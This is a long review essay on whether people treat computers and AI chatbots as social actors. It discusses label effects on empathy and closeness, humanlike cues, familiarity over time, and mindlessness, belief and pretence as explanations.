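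To test the effect of the label, the researchers told other participants that they would be talking to an AI, and again gave them either AI or human answers. All of these participants got the personal questions. Average closeness was 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human label (d of about 0.25). People also wrote less when they thought their partner was an AI, about 182 words compared with 198. They did not reveal less about themselves, at least by the same rough measure based on word counts, which agrees with the meta-analysis on self-disclosure.

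Participants felt less close to a partner labelled as AI, but their closeness grew almost as much as with a partner labelled as human. They first rated closeness before the personal exchange, when they knew only the partner's name, age, home and subject of study. Closeness then rose by 1.03 points with the AI label and 1.21 with the human label. More than half of the final gap already existed before the exchange began.

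It is less clear what participants felt close to. The researchers had collected all the answers in advance, so no partner reacted to anything a participant wrote. The AI answers came from Google's PaLM 2, which was told to invent six students and answer as them. Participants who were told their partner was an AI read about the life of a 25-year-old student who did not exist, and may have felt close to that character rather than to an AI system. The AI may also have had an advantage because it could invent its answers. The six people who supplied the human answers had to use their own memories, were told to answer within 90 seconds, and had good reasons to be guarded with strangers.

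The study used only six human and six AI partners for each set of questions, so the finding that AI "outperforms" humans may not extend to other people or other models. This limitation does not apply to the effect of the label, because both groups read the same answers. Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to use a game to compare trust, but almost half of the participants handed over the maximum amount, which left too little variation to analyse.

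### The same sympathy under two names

Empathy is a hard test of whether people respond to AI and human partners alike, since they may care whether anyone actually feels it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional experiences and received AI-generated replies that were attributed either to a human or to AI. They found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and models. Participants who suspected, without being prompted, that AI had helped to write a "human" reply also rated it lower.

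Zhao (2025) repeated the first of these experiments for a class at Stanford, in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* Participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while another participant or an AI supposedly wrote a reply, and then read one written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (the original used GPT-4). Zhao recruited 348 people and analysed 272, mainly because 66 had failed an attention check. Participants rated replies as more empathic when they were labelled as human, with a d of 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original. The effect replicated, but the interval around Zhao's estimate, roughly 0.2 to 0.7, includes the earlier result, so there is no good evidence that the effect has grown.

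Ratings under the AI label were still high, averaging about 8.5 out of 10 in Zhao's main test, compared with 9.2 for the supposed humans.

People may have reasons other than prejudice for the lower ratings. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered most for replies that stressed shared feeling and care, and many people would doubt an AI system that writes "I feel your pain." Similarly, Zhao found a significant gap for sharing feelings and for caring, but not for understanding (p = 0.08). People may also value a human reply because it shows that someone spent time on it.

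In four experiments with 556 people, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of selected members of the public and trained crisis responders, whether or not they were told who wrote them. This does not contradict Rubin and colleagues, who kept the words the same and changed only the label. An AI label can lower a reply's rating, but the reply can still be rated above a person's if it is sufficiently warmer. The participants were also judging replies to someone else's troubles, so they had less reason to mind if the writer did not care.

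The review *AI-Generated Empathy* describes the same two opposing effects, in which AI wording raises ratings of empathy and an AI label lowers them. It adds that people still prefer human empathy, even in some cases where they rate the AI's higher. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this split, so empathy ratings are evidently a poor predictor of whom people want to hear from.

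### Which responses carry over

People do less to benefit machine partners than human ones. They share less with machines, feel less guilt towards them and break more promises to them, and in trust games they can be less generous even when a human would receive the money. They also make less effort to keep a conversation pleasant. Closeness and comfort carry over in part, but labelling the partner a machine reduces them by about a quarter to half of a standard deviation. On average, people behave almost as trustingly towards a machine as towards a human, adapt to it almost as much and reveal almost as much personal information, provided that the machine performs as well as the human.

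Zhou and colleagues suggested that this pattern arises because people value a capable machine as much as a human for what it can do, but not for its own sake. That fits most of the evidence. It also makes the equal results weaker evidence for the original thesis, because people can rely on a machine that has proved reliable without following a social rule, just as they can rely on a good map. Self-disclosure can also benefit the speaker, whoever is listening.

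Synchrony and personal distance are better evidence for the thesis, because falling into step with a robot or keeping a polite distance from a virtual figure has no obvious practical benefit. The Threshold Model of Social Influence, which Zhou and colleagues discuss, predicts that such low-level reactions will be the same for humans and machines, while deliberate ones will be stronger towards humans. The smiles in the mock job interview fit this theory less well. People rarely smile at a loudspeaker deliberately, but students smiled less often when they thought they were talking to a computer.

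## Humanlike cues and familiarity

Reeves and Nass thought that a few social cues were enough to make people respond socially to a machine, and that experience with computers made no difference. If people stop responding socially to machines they know well, or do so only with very humanlike ones, social responses are not universal.

### More cues, up to a point

If a few humanlike cues are enough to trigger a social response, adding more should change little. The early finding that a voice produced no more politeness than plain text fits this idea. Later experiments suggest that the number and mix of cues matter, but that more cues are not always better.

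*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes two experiments on humanlike cues in chatbots. Araujo (2018) gave one chatbot a human name, Jamie, and an informal style, and another a machine-like name and a formal style. People found the first more humanlike and felt more social presence, the sense of dealing with another social being. Seeger and colleagues (2021) compared human identity cues such as a name, verbal cues such as small talk, and non-verbal cues such as emoticons and typing indicators. Non-verbal cues made a chatbot seem less humanlike on their own, but more humanlike when combined with human identity or verbal cues.

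*Automated social presence in artificial agents* (Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues, 2026) combined 165 studies with a total of 54,917 participants. Customers who felt more social presence were much more satisfied, engaged and loyal, while the link with psychological well-being was weaker. Several combinations of features, such as the agent's name, appearance and range of knowledge, could produce the feeling of presence, and no single feature was responsible for it.

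These are associations with a feeling, so they do not show the effect of adding a humanlike cue. A customer who is satisfied with a quick refund may remember the chatbot as good company because of that satisfaction. Borges and Gill also cite a 2021 meta-analysis of 108 samples by Blut and colleagues, in which more humanlike machines moderately increased people's intention to use them. The effect came more from the machines seeming intelligent, useful and easy to use than from rapport. Humanlike cues may therefore work partly as signs of quality.

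Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effect of stronger cues. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of one LLM, Llama-3.1-70B, that made its replies more "relationship-seeking", with more humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to create five versions of the model, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unaltered) to +1 (very warm). They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the versions and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

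On 100-point scales, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. Appeal peaked at a moderate relationship-seeking setting (+0.5) and fell at the strongest. The strongest version's replies were still coherent, so garbled writing does not explain the drop. Kirk and colleagues suggested that heavy displays of emotion and claims of lived experience went beyond what people expect from a machine. That is plausible, but the experiment changed these features together, so it cannot show which of them lowered appeal.

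*Humanizing Machines* (2025) gives a related explanation for why cues backfire. A name, a realistic face or a conversational manner leads users to expect intelligence and social skill, so they judge the system harshly when it makes mistakes or reasons poorly. On this view, the right amount of humanlikeness depends on what the system can do. Responses to cues may also vary by country. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a more humanlike design made a chatbot seem more humanlike overall, but the effect was not significant in Egypt, India or Japan.

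### The argument from novelty

Juquelier and colleagues also found that the effects of social presence were weaker in long-term encounters, which suggests that familiarity matters. Heyselaar had already proposed that people may respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Reeves and Nass explained social responses by evolution, and thirty years is far too short for human brains to evolve. If they were right, people should still be polite to a desktop computer.
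2. People rate a technology more favourably while it is new, and this advantage soon fades. For example, children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but the benefit had shrunk after three weeks.
3. The Stanford participants used computers daily, but mainly for email and word processing. A computer that behaved socially was new to them.
4. Later experiments found social responses to machines that were new at the time, such as a talking navigation system in 2005, but not to machines that had become familiar.
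5. In her own experiment in 2022, students were not polite to a desktop computer.

Heyselaar concluded that people may stop treating today's chatbots and robots as social actors within a generation.

Her experiment is good evidence against a large and permanent effect, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Higher ratings for new technology cannot explain the original politeness result. Both groups at Stanford had taken a lesson from an equally novel computer, so novelty should have raised their ratings equally. The argument works only if novelty strengthens the social rule itself, and neither the robot tutors nor general enthusiasm for new gadgets shows that it does.

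Heyselaar's division of later experiments into new and familiar machines is also doubtful, because it counts a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 as familiar but Amazon's Alexa as new. Few people in 2003 had ever had a conversation with a program, and few had met a humanoid robot by 2021. Unless researchers measure how new a machine is to the participants, they can easily call it familiar after the experiment has failed. The 2003 experiment is apparently the one by Shechtman and Horowitz, which is evidence against equivalence rather than occurrence.

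Experienced computer users also pose a problem for the argument. They responded more to flattery than novices did, but if the argument were right, they would have responded less.

### Evolved responses and learned scripts

Reeves and Nass would not have expected familiarity to matter. They argued that people evolved in a world where only living things, and mainly other people, behaved in richly social ways, and so people take such behaviour at face value by default. Remembering that it comes from a machine takes effort. Experience might help someone who makes that effort, but it would not change the default.

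This argument wrongly assumes that automatic responses must have evolved. Literate adults cannot look at a word without reading it, even though writing is too recent for people to have evolved that response. If practice can make reading automatic, it might also change how people automatically respond to machines.

A social script is a person's learned model of how a familiar situation usually goes, such as ordering a drink in a bar. The original thesis holds that people unthinkingly use their scripts for dealing with people when they deal with machines. In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) argued that people have since had enough practice with machines to form separate scripts for them, which they apply just as unthinkingly. Someone who gives a voice assistant a curt command may be following such a script, without having reflected that the assistant has no feelings.

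They gave three reasons for the change. First, people know computers far better than they used to. The share of American households with a computer rose from under 40% in 1997 to over 80% in 2016. Second, machines offer many more social cues. Third, people now interact with the same machine repeatedly.

The three accounts make different predictions.

| Account | As people get to know a machine | When they meet a new kind of machine |
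|---|---|---|
| Reeves and Nass | Social responses stay the same | They respond as they would to a person |
| Heyselaar | Social responses fade | Social responses return, then fade |
| Gambino and colleagues | Responses settle into a routine that may differ from the human one | They use a script for machines if they have one that fits, or one for people if they do not |

The idea of machine scripts is the hardest to test, because almost any difference between how people treat machines and humans could count as a new script. Gambino and colleagues acknowledged that researchers still had to find out which scripts exist. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to describe a script in advance and then check whether experienced users follow it even when distracted or rushed.

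*Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents were 14.5% more polite and formal than messages to LLM assistants, and 5.3% more grammatically fluent. Messages to the assistants were shorter and more direct, but contained about as much detail and emotion. People may have learned a script for machines that leaves out the courtesies, or they may deliberately choose not to polish a message to a program because they see no point in it. The messages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

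### Weeks with the same chatbot

Studies that follow the same people over time avoid comparing different generations of users. Heyselaar cites one by Croes and Antheunis, in which people talked to the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. They were enthusiastic at first, but with each session they rated the chatbot as less likeable and believable and the conversations as less intimate. According to Tilburg University, where the researchers worked, more than a hundred people took part, mostly students, and Mitsuku had won a prize for the best social chatbot four times.

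This fits the novelty hypothesis, but people may also have come to like Mitsuku less because they discovered its limits. It predated LLM assistants and relied on hand-written rules, so repeated conversations were likely to expose its stock answers. A person who kept giving stock answers would also become less likeable.

Tedium is another possible explanation, since the experiment had no control group, as Guingrich and Graziano (2025) noted in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. In their own study, they randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks with either the companion chatbot Replika or word games. This kind of comparison can show whether enthusiasm for a chatbot fades faster than enthusiasm for any daily chore, but they used it to study people's social lives and found that the chatbot had no significant overall effect.

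Novelty may also wear off within days. In *Connect With Me*, a two-week study, people spent about 19 minutes with a chatbot on the first day and 8 on the last. Most of the drop came by the third day, and use was fairly steady after that.

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best evidence on repeated use of an LLM, because the model stayed the same throughout and participants did not choose their version. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by about 0.17 points per session, or roughly 3 points over the month, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by about 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points over the month.

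Humanlike cues came to matter less as people got to know the model. This was not simply a loss of interest with familiarity, because the cold versions did not lose appeal. Individuals also differed. The researchers' classification implies that about 59% of participants liked their chatbot more over time and 41% liked it less, although it counts even slight changes.

Other responses grew stronger. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and these ratings rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Meanwhile, they felt less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues interpreted this combination as growing attachment to something people enjoyed less.

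At the end of the month, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The Stanford group studied everyday courtesies of this sort. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as among people in a separate trial who had talked to the chatbot only once, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in that trial. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is the opposite of what Heyselaar's hypothesis predicts. It fits how people treat each other, since they usually take more trouble saying goodbye to someone they have seen every day than to a stranger.

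The number of sessions can determine what a study appears to show. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai talk once a week to a new, plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The table shows how many points lower they rated this chatbot than they had rated their own companions.

| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
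|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Ratings fell sharply by the second week and then rose, so a shorter study could have found only cooling or only warming, depending on when it began and ended. Hwang and colleagues emphasised the recovery and projected that a few more sessions would close the gap. But by the fourth week most ratings had only returned to about where they started, and only 84 people remained. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, their departure explains part of the recovery.

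People can also appear to grow closer to a chatbot over time. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), people felt closer to a chatbot after the second session (2.89) than after the first (2.60). *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* followed 25 Replika users through interviews over 12 weeks and found that their relationships formed gradually, much as friendships do. Like the companion users recruited by Hwang and colleagues, these participants had chosen to use such an app. Anyone who tried one and lost interest would probably not have been available to interview.

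None of these studies followed people from the first time they used any chatbot. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a third of participants had already used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. The results show what happens as people get to know one chatbot, which may differ from what happens over years of using chatbots.

### Comparing one year with another

Studying longer-term change requires comparing results across years, which one chatbot experiment makes possible. In *Menselijke chatbots*, Liebrecht and Van der Weegen (2019) tested whether customer service chatbots benefit from a "conversational human voice", a more personal, informal writing style. This style increased social presence, which in turn improved people's attitude to the brand and made the brand seem warmer.

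*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) reports a near-replication. The humanlike style again increased social presence and, through it, improved attitudes to the brand. But the effects were generally smaller than in the original study, and the style had no significant total effect on warmth.

People may have become less sensitive to a friendly style because they now see it everywhere. Their standards may also have risen, so that a few informal phrases no longer impress people used to LLMs. The original estimates may have been too high. A smaller difference in how people respond to two chatbots does not mean that they respond less socially to chatbots in general, because they might respond more strongly to both.

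Other evidence suggests that social responses grow stronger as people get used to AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) tracked the metaphors people used for AI over twelve months. The metaphors became 34% more humanlike and 41% warmer. More people compared AI to a friend or teacher, and fewer compared it to a computer or search engine.

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's wording, largely without noticing. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that people did this about as much with LLMs as with other people, across eight languages. An earlier study by Bhatt and Rios (2021) found that people adapted differently to bots than to humans. The later paper attributes the difference to the older bots' often incoherent replies, which disrupted the conversation. If so, people's speech habits need not have changed between the studies, since the machines improved enough for those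 habits to work.

In all of these comparisons, chatbots improved while people were getting used to them, so the two effects are hard to separate. Suppose better chatbots strengthen a social response by 0.3 standard deviations and familiarity weakens it by 0.3. A comparison of 2019 with 2026 would then find no change, just as it would if neither had any effect. A decline of 0.1 could likewise come from a small familiarity effect alone, or from a large one mostly offset by better chatbots.

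Heyselaar avoided half of this problem by keeping the computer simple. But a desktop that displays plain text is now old-fashioned as well as familiar. Her participants may have ignored its social cues because they were used to computers, or because the cues seemed weak compared with those of a phone that talks. Borges and Gill argue that the threshold for a social response has risen as people's understanding of technology has improved, so a plain text box is no longer enough. They think an AI agent can now cross that threshold by having its own phone number or a place in a group chat. In one group chat, a friend was hurt that an agent Borges had built had not reacted to a photo of her baby. Their evidence is two months of Borges's own experience and twelve interviews, so the idea remains untested.

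### Separating familiarity from better machines

An experiment could separate the two by keeping the chatbots fixed and randomly assigning people's experience with them. Researchers would store an older and a newer model on their own computers, so that no company could update them. They would recruit people who had rarely used a chatbot and randomly assign them either to talk with one of the models every day for several weeks or to spend the same amount of time on word games.

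Everyone would then complete a task with a chatbot and rate its work. Half would give their ratings to the chatbot itself, and half would give them on paper to an independent organisation. If familiarity weakens politeness, the gap between those ratings should be smaller among regular users than among people who had played word games. Some regular users would do the task with the model they knew and others with the one they did not. This would show whether they had got used to one chatbot or to chatbots in general. Comparing the older and newer models among people who had played word games would measure the effect of better technology.

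Repeating the final test every few years, with the same stored models and new participants, would show how the public was changing. The problem of the old desktop would partly remain, since stored models also become dated. Adding the newest model each time would help. If a social response had disappeared for the old models but not for the new one, that would suggest people's standards had risen.

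Such an experiment would need about 3,100 people, with about 780 in each of four groups, to detect a difference of 0.2 between two politeness effects. Kirk and colleagues recruited 3,534 people across their two trials, so a sample of this size is feasible. It may be harder to find that many adults who have rarely used a chatbot, and those who remain are probably unusual in other ways.

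## Mindlessness, belief and pretence as explanations

Whether people will keep responding socially to machines they know well depends on why they do it. Someone who thanks a chatbot because she thinks it has feelings should stop if she changes her mind, but she may carry on if she does it from habit. The Stanford group held that people respond socially without thinking. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed the group's experiments and gave this explanation its standard form.

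### An argument by elimination

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People apply social rules to computers.
2. They deny that computers merit such treatment, so they are not acting on a belief that the machine has feelings or intentions.
3. They are experienced users, so they are not confused about what a computer is.
4. They are responding to the computer itself, not to the programmer behind it.
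5. The response must therefore be mindless. Social cues set off a habit learned from dealing with people, and nobody stops to ask whether it fits.

In his 1992 talk, Nass said that experienced computer users "exhibit anthropomorphism". By 2000, he and Moon reserved that term for a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics" (quoted in Lombard and Xu, 2021, *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*). Under that definition, participants' denials seemed to rule anthropomorphism out.

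The conclusion does not follow, because the argument does not rule out every alternative. People might knowingly play along with the machine. They might also respond for non-social reasons, such as a good mood or confidence in a tool that has just worked. Nass and Moon admitted that their account did not pinpoint when or why mindless behaviour would occur, which makes the account hard to test.

### The photocopier experiment

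Nass and Moon took the idea of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, argued that people often get through social situations by following a script, without attending to details that matter. Their best-known experiment took place at a photocopier in a university library in New York. An experimenter approached each of 120 people just before they started copying and asked to go first.

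Some requests gave no reason, some gave a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and some gave an empty one ("May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?"). Everyone at a photocopier has to make copies, so a person who was paying attention should have treated the empty reason like no reason, while a person following the script "favour plus reason, so agree" should have treated it like a real one. Langer and colleagues counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

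| Request | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| Empty reason | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Real reason | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people start to think when a request inconveniences them.

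The evidence is thin. The key comparison is between nine of 15 people and 14 of 15, and an exact test on those groups alone gives a p-value of about 0.08. The published test was significant, but it combined the empty and real reasons. In the blog post *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, Gelman (2024) put the effect of the empty reason on small favours at 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. The evidence that the effect depends on the size of the favour is weaker still, because the standard error of that difference is 19 points. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis.

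Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, used the same kind of request in four studies. People were less willing to give way to someone who did not want to wait than to someone who felt sick, so they were apparently listening to the reason. Two of the studies also compared such reasons with Langer's original requests, and neither reproduced the original result. These were not exact repeats, and Langer and colleagues replied that they had always held that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". Gelman pointed out that this is a much weaker claim than the one the experiment became famous for.

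People plainly do some things by habit, but the photocopier experiment does little to show that habit governs conversation in general. Even at face value, it supports Langer's theory only for responses that take little effort, which is when the theory expects mindless behaviour. Giving a tutoring program an extra point out of ten fits the theory because it takes no effort. The theory fits less well when people spend more than a minute and a half on tedious colour comparisons for a computer that had helped them.

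### What a denial can show

The claim that people do not believe computers merit social treatment is based on what they said afterwards. "Computers don't deserve politeness", "I wasn't being polite" and "it never crossed my mind" mean different things, and only the last is directly relevant to whether the response was mindless.

Someone can sincerely say that computers don't deserve politeness and still have been pretending, just as a theatregoer who weeps for Hamlet will agree that nobody died. Participants who said "I wasn't being polite" could not know whether that was true, because someone who rated the computer 7 on screen could not tell that they would have rated it 6 on paper. "It never crossed my mind" is the most relevant denial, but people forget passing thoughts and may not want to admit to silly ones.

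Nass and colleagues wrote that people behave "as if" computers warranted human treatment while knowing that they do not. That description fits pretence as well as mindlessness. People also sometimes seem to notice what they are doing. Lombard and Xu cite a study by Fischer and colleagues (2011) in which some participants laughed when a robot greeted them, apparently because they found it odd. The laughter suggests that they had not overlooked what the robot was, though it does not show that they returned the greeting deliberately.

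Participants may also guess what an experimenter wants. Nobody in the politeness experiment guessed, but guessing is more likely when the instructions tell people to think of a computer as a teammate. Even with those instructions, the results do not fit the idea that participants simply obeyed, because the "blue team" label made no significant difference.

Their experience with computers supports the argument less than it seems to. It shows that they did not mistake the computer for something else, but they could still have been pretending, since people can only pretend that a machine is a person if they know it is not one.

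### Is the programmer the real audience?

People who seem to be addressing a machine may be addressing a person behind it. *Social Computing* compares this to shouting at a car on the road when the words are meant for the driver. Since people write programs, being polite to a program may be an ordinary way of being polite to a person.

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, ran two experiments to test whether people have a programmer in mind when they respond to a computer. In the first, everyone had the same session with a computer, but the researchers told some people they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The second experiment replaced the programmer with a person supposedly communicating over a network. The two groups responded differently in both experiments. Telling people about a programmer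 should have made no difference if they always had one in mind.

This is good evidence that people do not simply respond to a computer as if its programmer were speaking through it. They may still be vaguely aware that somebody wrote the software, but that awareness may affect them less than an explicit instruction to think of the programmer. The students who talked with the robot Pepper did report some thought of the human behind it.

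The result also creates two problems for the Stanford thesis. If people respond differently when they think they are dealing with a human, they do not treat computers and humans equally. And since the session was identical, the cues alone cannot have determined the response. A defender of mindlessness could reply that people first form a belief about whether they are dealing with a human or a computer, and then respond out of habit. That is reasonable, but it gives belief a role that the original account left out.

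When a program runs over a network, it is less clear whom or what people are responding to. *Social Responses to Computers in Cloud Computing Environment* (Hong and Sundar, 2011) found that people using programs over the internet judged the system by its service provider rather than by the machine in front of them. Hong and Sundar added that if people no longer respond socially to computers in such settings, researchers would have to rethink the mindlessness account.

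Most LLM chatbots work this way, since they run on a company's servers and carry its branding. A user who gives one a generous rating might be thinking of the chatbot, the company or the staff who will read the feedback. So even if people responded to the 1990s desktop itself, researchers cannot assume the same of chatbots. They could test this with Sundar and Nass's method, telling some users that the rating goes to the developers and others that it only adjusts the program.

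### Believing that the machine has a mind

The most direct alternative to mindlessness is deliberate attribution, in which a person has considered the matter, thinks that the machine has a mind, feelings or intentions, and acts on that belief. This explains a behaviour only if the person both holds the belief and acts because of it. If someone believes that a chatbot has feelings but thanks it out of habit, the belief does not explain the thanks.

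Even someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that a chatbot can feel may thank it, since doing so takes a second. That person would truthfully tell an interviewer that chatbots probably have no feelings, which is another reason why such denials are weak evidence against belief as an explanation.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed the most influential theory of when people see humanlike minds in other things. They defined anthropomorphism as attributing humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to nonhuman agents, and named three factors that affect it:

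- Elicited agent knowledge: people know more about humans than about other agents, so they use that knowledge as a starting point when something unfamiliar seems to act by itself.
- Effectance motivation: people want to understand and predict what is around them, and treating a puzzling machine as if it had intentions can help.
- Sociality motivation: people want company, and those who lack it look harder for signs of a mind.

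The theory predicts that people will anthropomorphise more when they are lonely, when a machine is unpredictable and when they know little about how it works. It also predicts that children will do so more than adults. Lombard and Xu mention children who thought that Furby, a talking toy, could understand language and might one day die. The children seem to have really believed this.

However, evidence for the three factors does not show that adults hold such beliefs. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) point out in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* that Epley and colleagues regarded anthropomorphism as partly automatic. A lonely person might be quick to hear warmth in a machine's reply without concluding that the machine cares. If that person is then kind to the machine, the theory can explain the kindness as the result of either a belief or an automatic response.

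### Playing along

According to the pretence account, people know what the machine is but treat it as they would a character. Clark and Fischer (2023) proposed this in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, comparing social robots to hand puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. A frog puppet is a piece of cloth that depicts a frog with a personality. A child can talk to the frog and laugh at its jokes while knowing that there is a hand inside. Clark and Fischer argued that people do the same with robots and virtual assistants, jointly pretending to be dealing with the character rather than the machine.

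This account explains several things that puzzled the Stanford group. Experts can play along just as novices can. People who are kind to a machine can honestly say that it doesn't deserve kindness, and they may laugh when it greets them because they enjoy the game. The account can also explain why some people refuse to respond socially at all, as some adults refuse to talk to puppets.

Researchers commenting in the same journal raised two main objections to the article. Petersen and Almor, in *Anthropomorphism, not depiction, explains interaction with social robots*, argued that more general mental processes explain the behaviour better, because people respond in similar ways to things that depict nobody. For instance, people plead with cars that won't start. Eng, Yam and Gray, in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, argued that when people meet something that moves and talks,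 they treat it as an agent with a mind, not as a representation of one.

The original experiments are also difficult to explain as pretence, because the impersonal text computer in the first politeness study offered hardly any character to play along with. Pretence is a more convincing explanation for how people treat chatbots with a name and a personality, and for visible gestures such as thanking them or saying goodbye, than for slightly higher ratings on a list of adjectives.

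Pretence can also be hard to tell from habit. A reader absorbed in a novel cares about the heroine without repeatedly deciding to. If playing along becomes that effortless, it differs from habit only in that the person could say what they were doing if asked, and could stop.

### Two processes instead of one

Lombard and Xu accepted both mindlessness and anthropomorphism as explanations. They proposed that people can respond socially to a machine with or without thought, and that the machine's cues influence which happens. Faces, gaze, gestures, humanlike voices and humanlike or animal-like shapes are "primary" cues, any one of which is enough to make a machine seem like a social being. Language, size, motion and machine-like voices are "secondary" cues, which have a weaker effect.

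Machines with many strong social cues should tend to produce mindless responses. If people respond just as socially to something with few or weak cues, they have probably put thought into their response, as when a driver names a car.

This reverses the usual reading of the Stanford experiments, which takes social responses to a plain text computer as the best evidence of mindlessness. According to Lombard and Xu's theory, a strong social response to such a machine is more likely to be mindful. A text chatbot is a borderline case because it has no primary cues but uses a great deal of language.

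The theory is difficult to refute because it holds that every media technology has some potential to evoke social responses, that people differ, and that the response may be mindless or mindful. Lombard and Xu also argued that treating a machine differently from a human is not evidence against their view, since people treat strangers, friends and children differently too. Their claim about cues is the part an experiment could refute. If it is right, distraction should, for example, weaken social responses to a plain text program more than responses to a talking humanoid robot.

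The threshold model of social influence, described earlier, separates quick responses from considered ones. According to the psychologist Jim Blascovich, who developed it for virtual reality, a figure affects people once it seems real enough. It doesn't have to seem as real if they think a person controls it or if the response is quick. One person could therefore react mindlessly to a machine in some ways and thoughtfully in others within the same minute.

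### Experiments that tried to separate them

Kim and Sundar (2012), in *Anthropomorphism of computers*, looked for mindless anthropomorphism on a health website. They built versions with and without a humanlike character, and with more or less interactivity. They measured mindful anthropomorphism by asking participants directly whether the site seemed humanlike, natural or lifelike, and mindless anthropomorphism by asking how well words such as "likeable", "sociable", "friendly" and "personal" described it. Participants denied that the site was humanlike but still described it with words of the second kind, and Kim and Sundar concluded that people anthropomorphise mindlessly.

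The weak point is the second set of questions. People often call software "friendly" and mean only that it is easy to use, so the word does not show that participants responded to the site as they would to a person. Xu and colleagues add that people may think carefully about such ratings, and that Kim and Sundar had asked participants to direct their answers to the character on the site instead of to the site itself. The experiment shows that people will use words like "friendly" for a website while denying that it is humanlike, but it cannot show whether they do so without thinking.

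Lee (2010) tried a different approach in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* She reasoned that if people respond to flattery because they see the computer as humanlike, flattery should work better coming from a cartoon character than as text alone. If they respond mindlessly, it should work better on people who think less analytically or have less attention to spare.

The cartoon character made the computer seem more attractive and trustworthy but did not strengthen the effect of flattery. The recorded voice in Lee's *The more humanlike, the better* did not strengthen it either, although participants rated a computer with that voice more positively than one with synthetic speech and followed its suggestions more. Lee counted this as evidence against anthropomorphism. But a cartoon gives people little reason to believe that a program has a mind, so the theory that people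 deliberately attribute minds to computers does not clearly predict a stronger effect. The null results are at least as much of a problem for cue-based accounts, which predict that more humanlike cues will produce stronger social responses.

Less analytical people responded more to flattery, as the mindlessness explanation predicts. Lee warned that thinking less analytically is not the same as being mindless, and that such people may enjoy praise more or be more willing to play along.

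Giving people a second task to do simultaneously is a better test, because the experimenter controls how much attention they have. Published accounts of Lee's result conflict. In one, people who could concentrate liked the flattering computer more but also grew suspicious of its claims and tended to dismiss its answers, and the second task removed the suspicion and the tendency to dismiss answers. Xu and colleagues report the opposite, that people under greater mental load became more suspicious. The first account would suggest that people need attention to doubt a flatterer, which fits mindlessness, while the second would count against mindlessness.

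Xu and colleagues ran the largest study of the question, with 834 people recruited online. Participants compared pairs drawn from 14 technologies, ranging from hardcover books to humanoid robots. They rated how much the two differed in trustworthiness and in how much each made them feel they were with another social being. One group first marked, on lists of social cues and human characteristics, which ones each technology could present. The other group only made the comparisons.

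Xu and colleagues expected the two groups to differ if social responses depend on thinking about cues, and to agree if people process cues mindlessly. They used the ratings to calculate how far apart each group placed the technologies. The two sets of distances correlated strongly, at 0.94 for social presence and 0.90 for trustworthiness, and the researchers concluded that mindlessness explains more.

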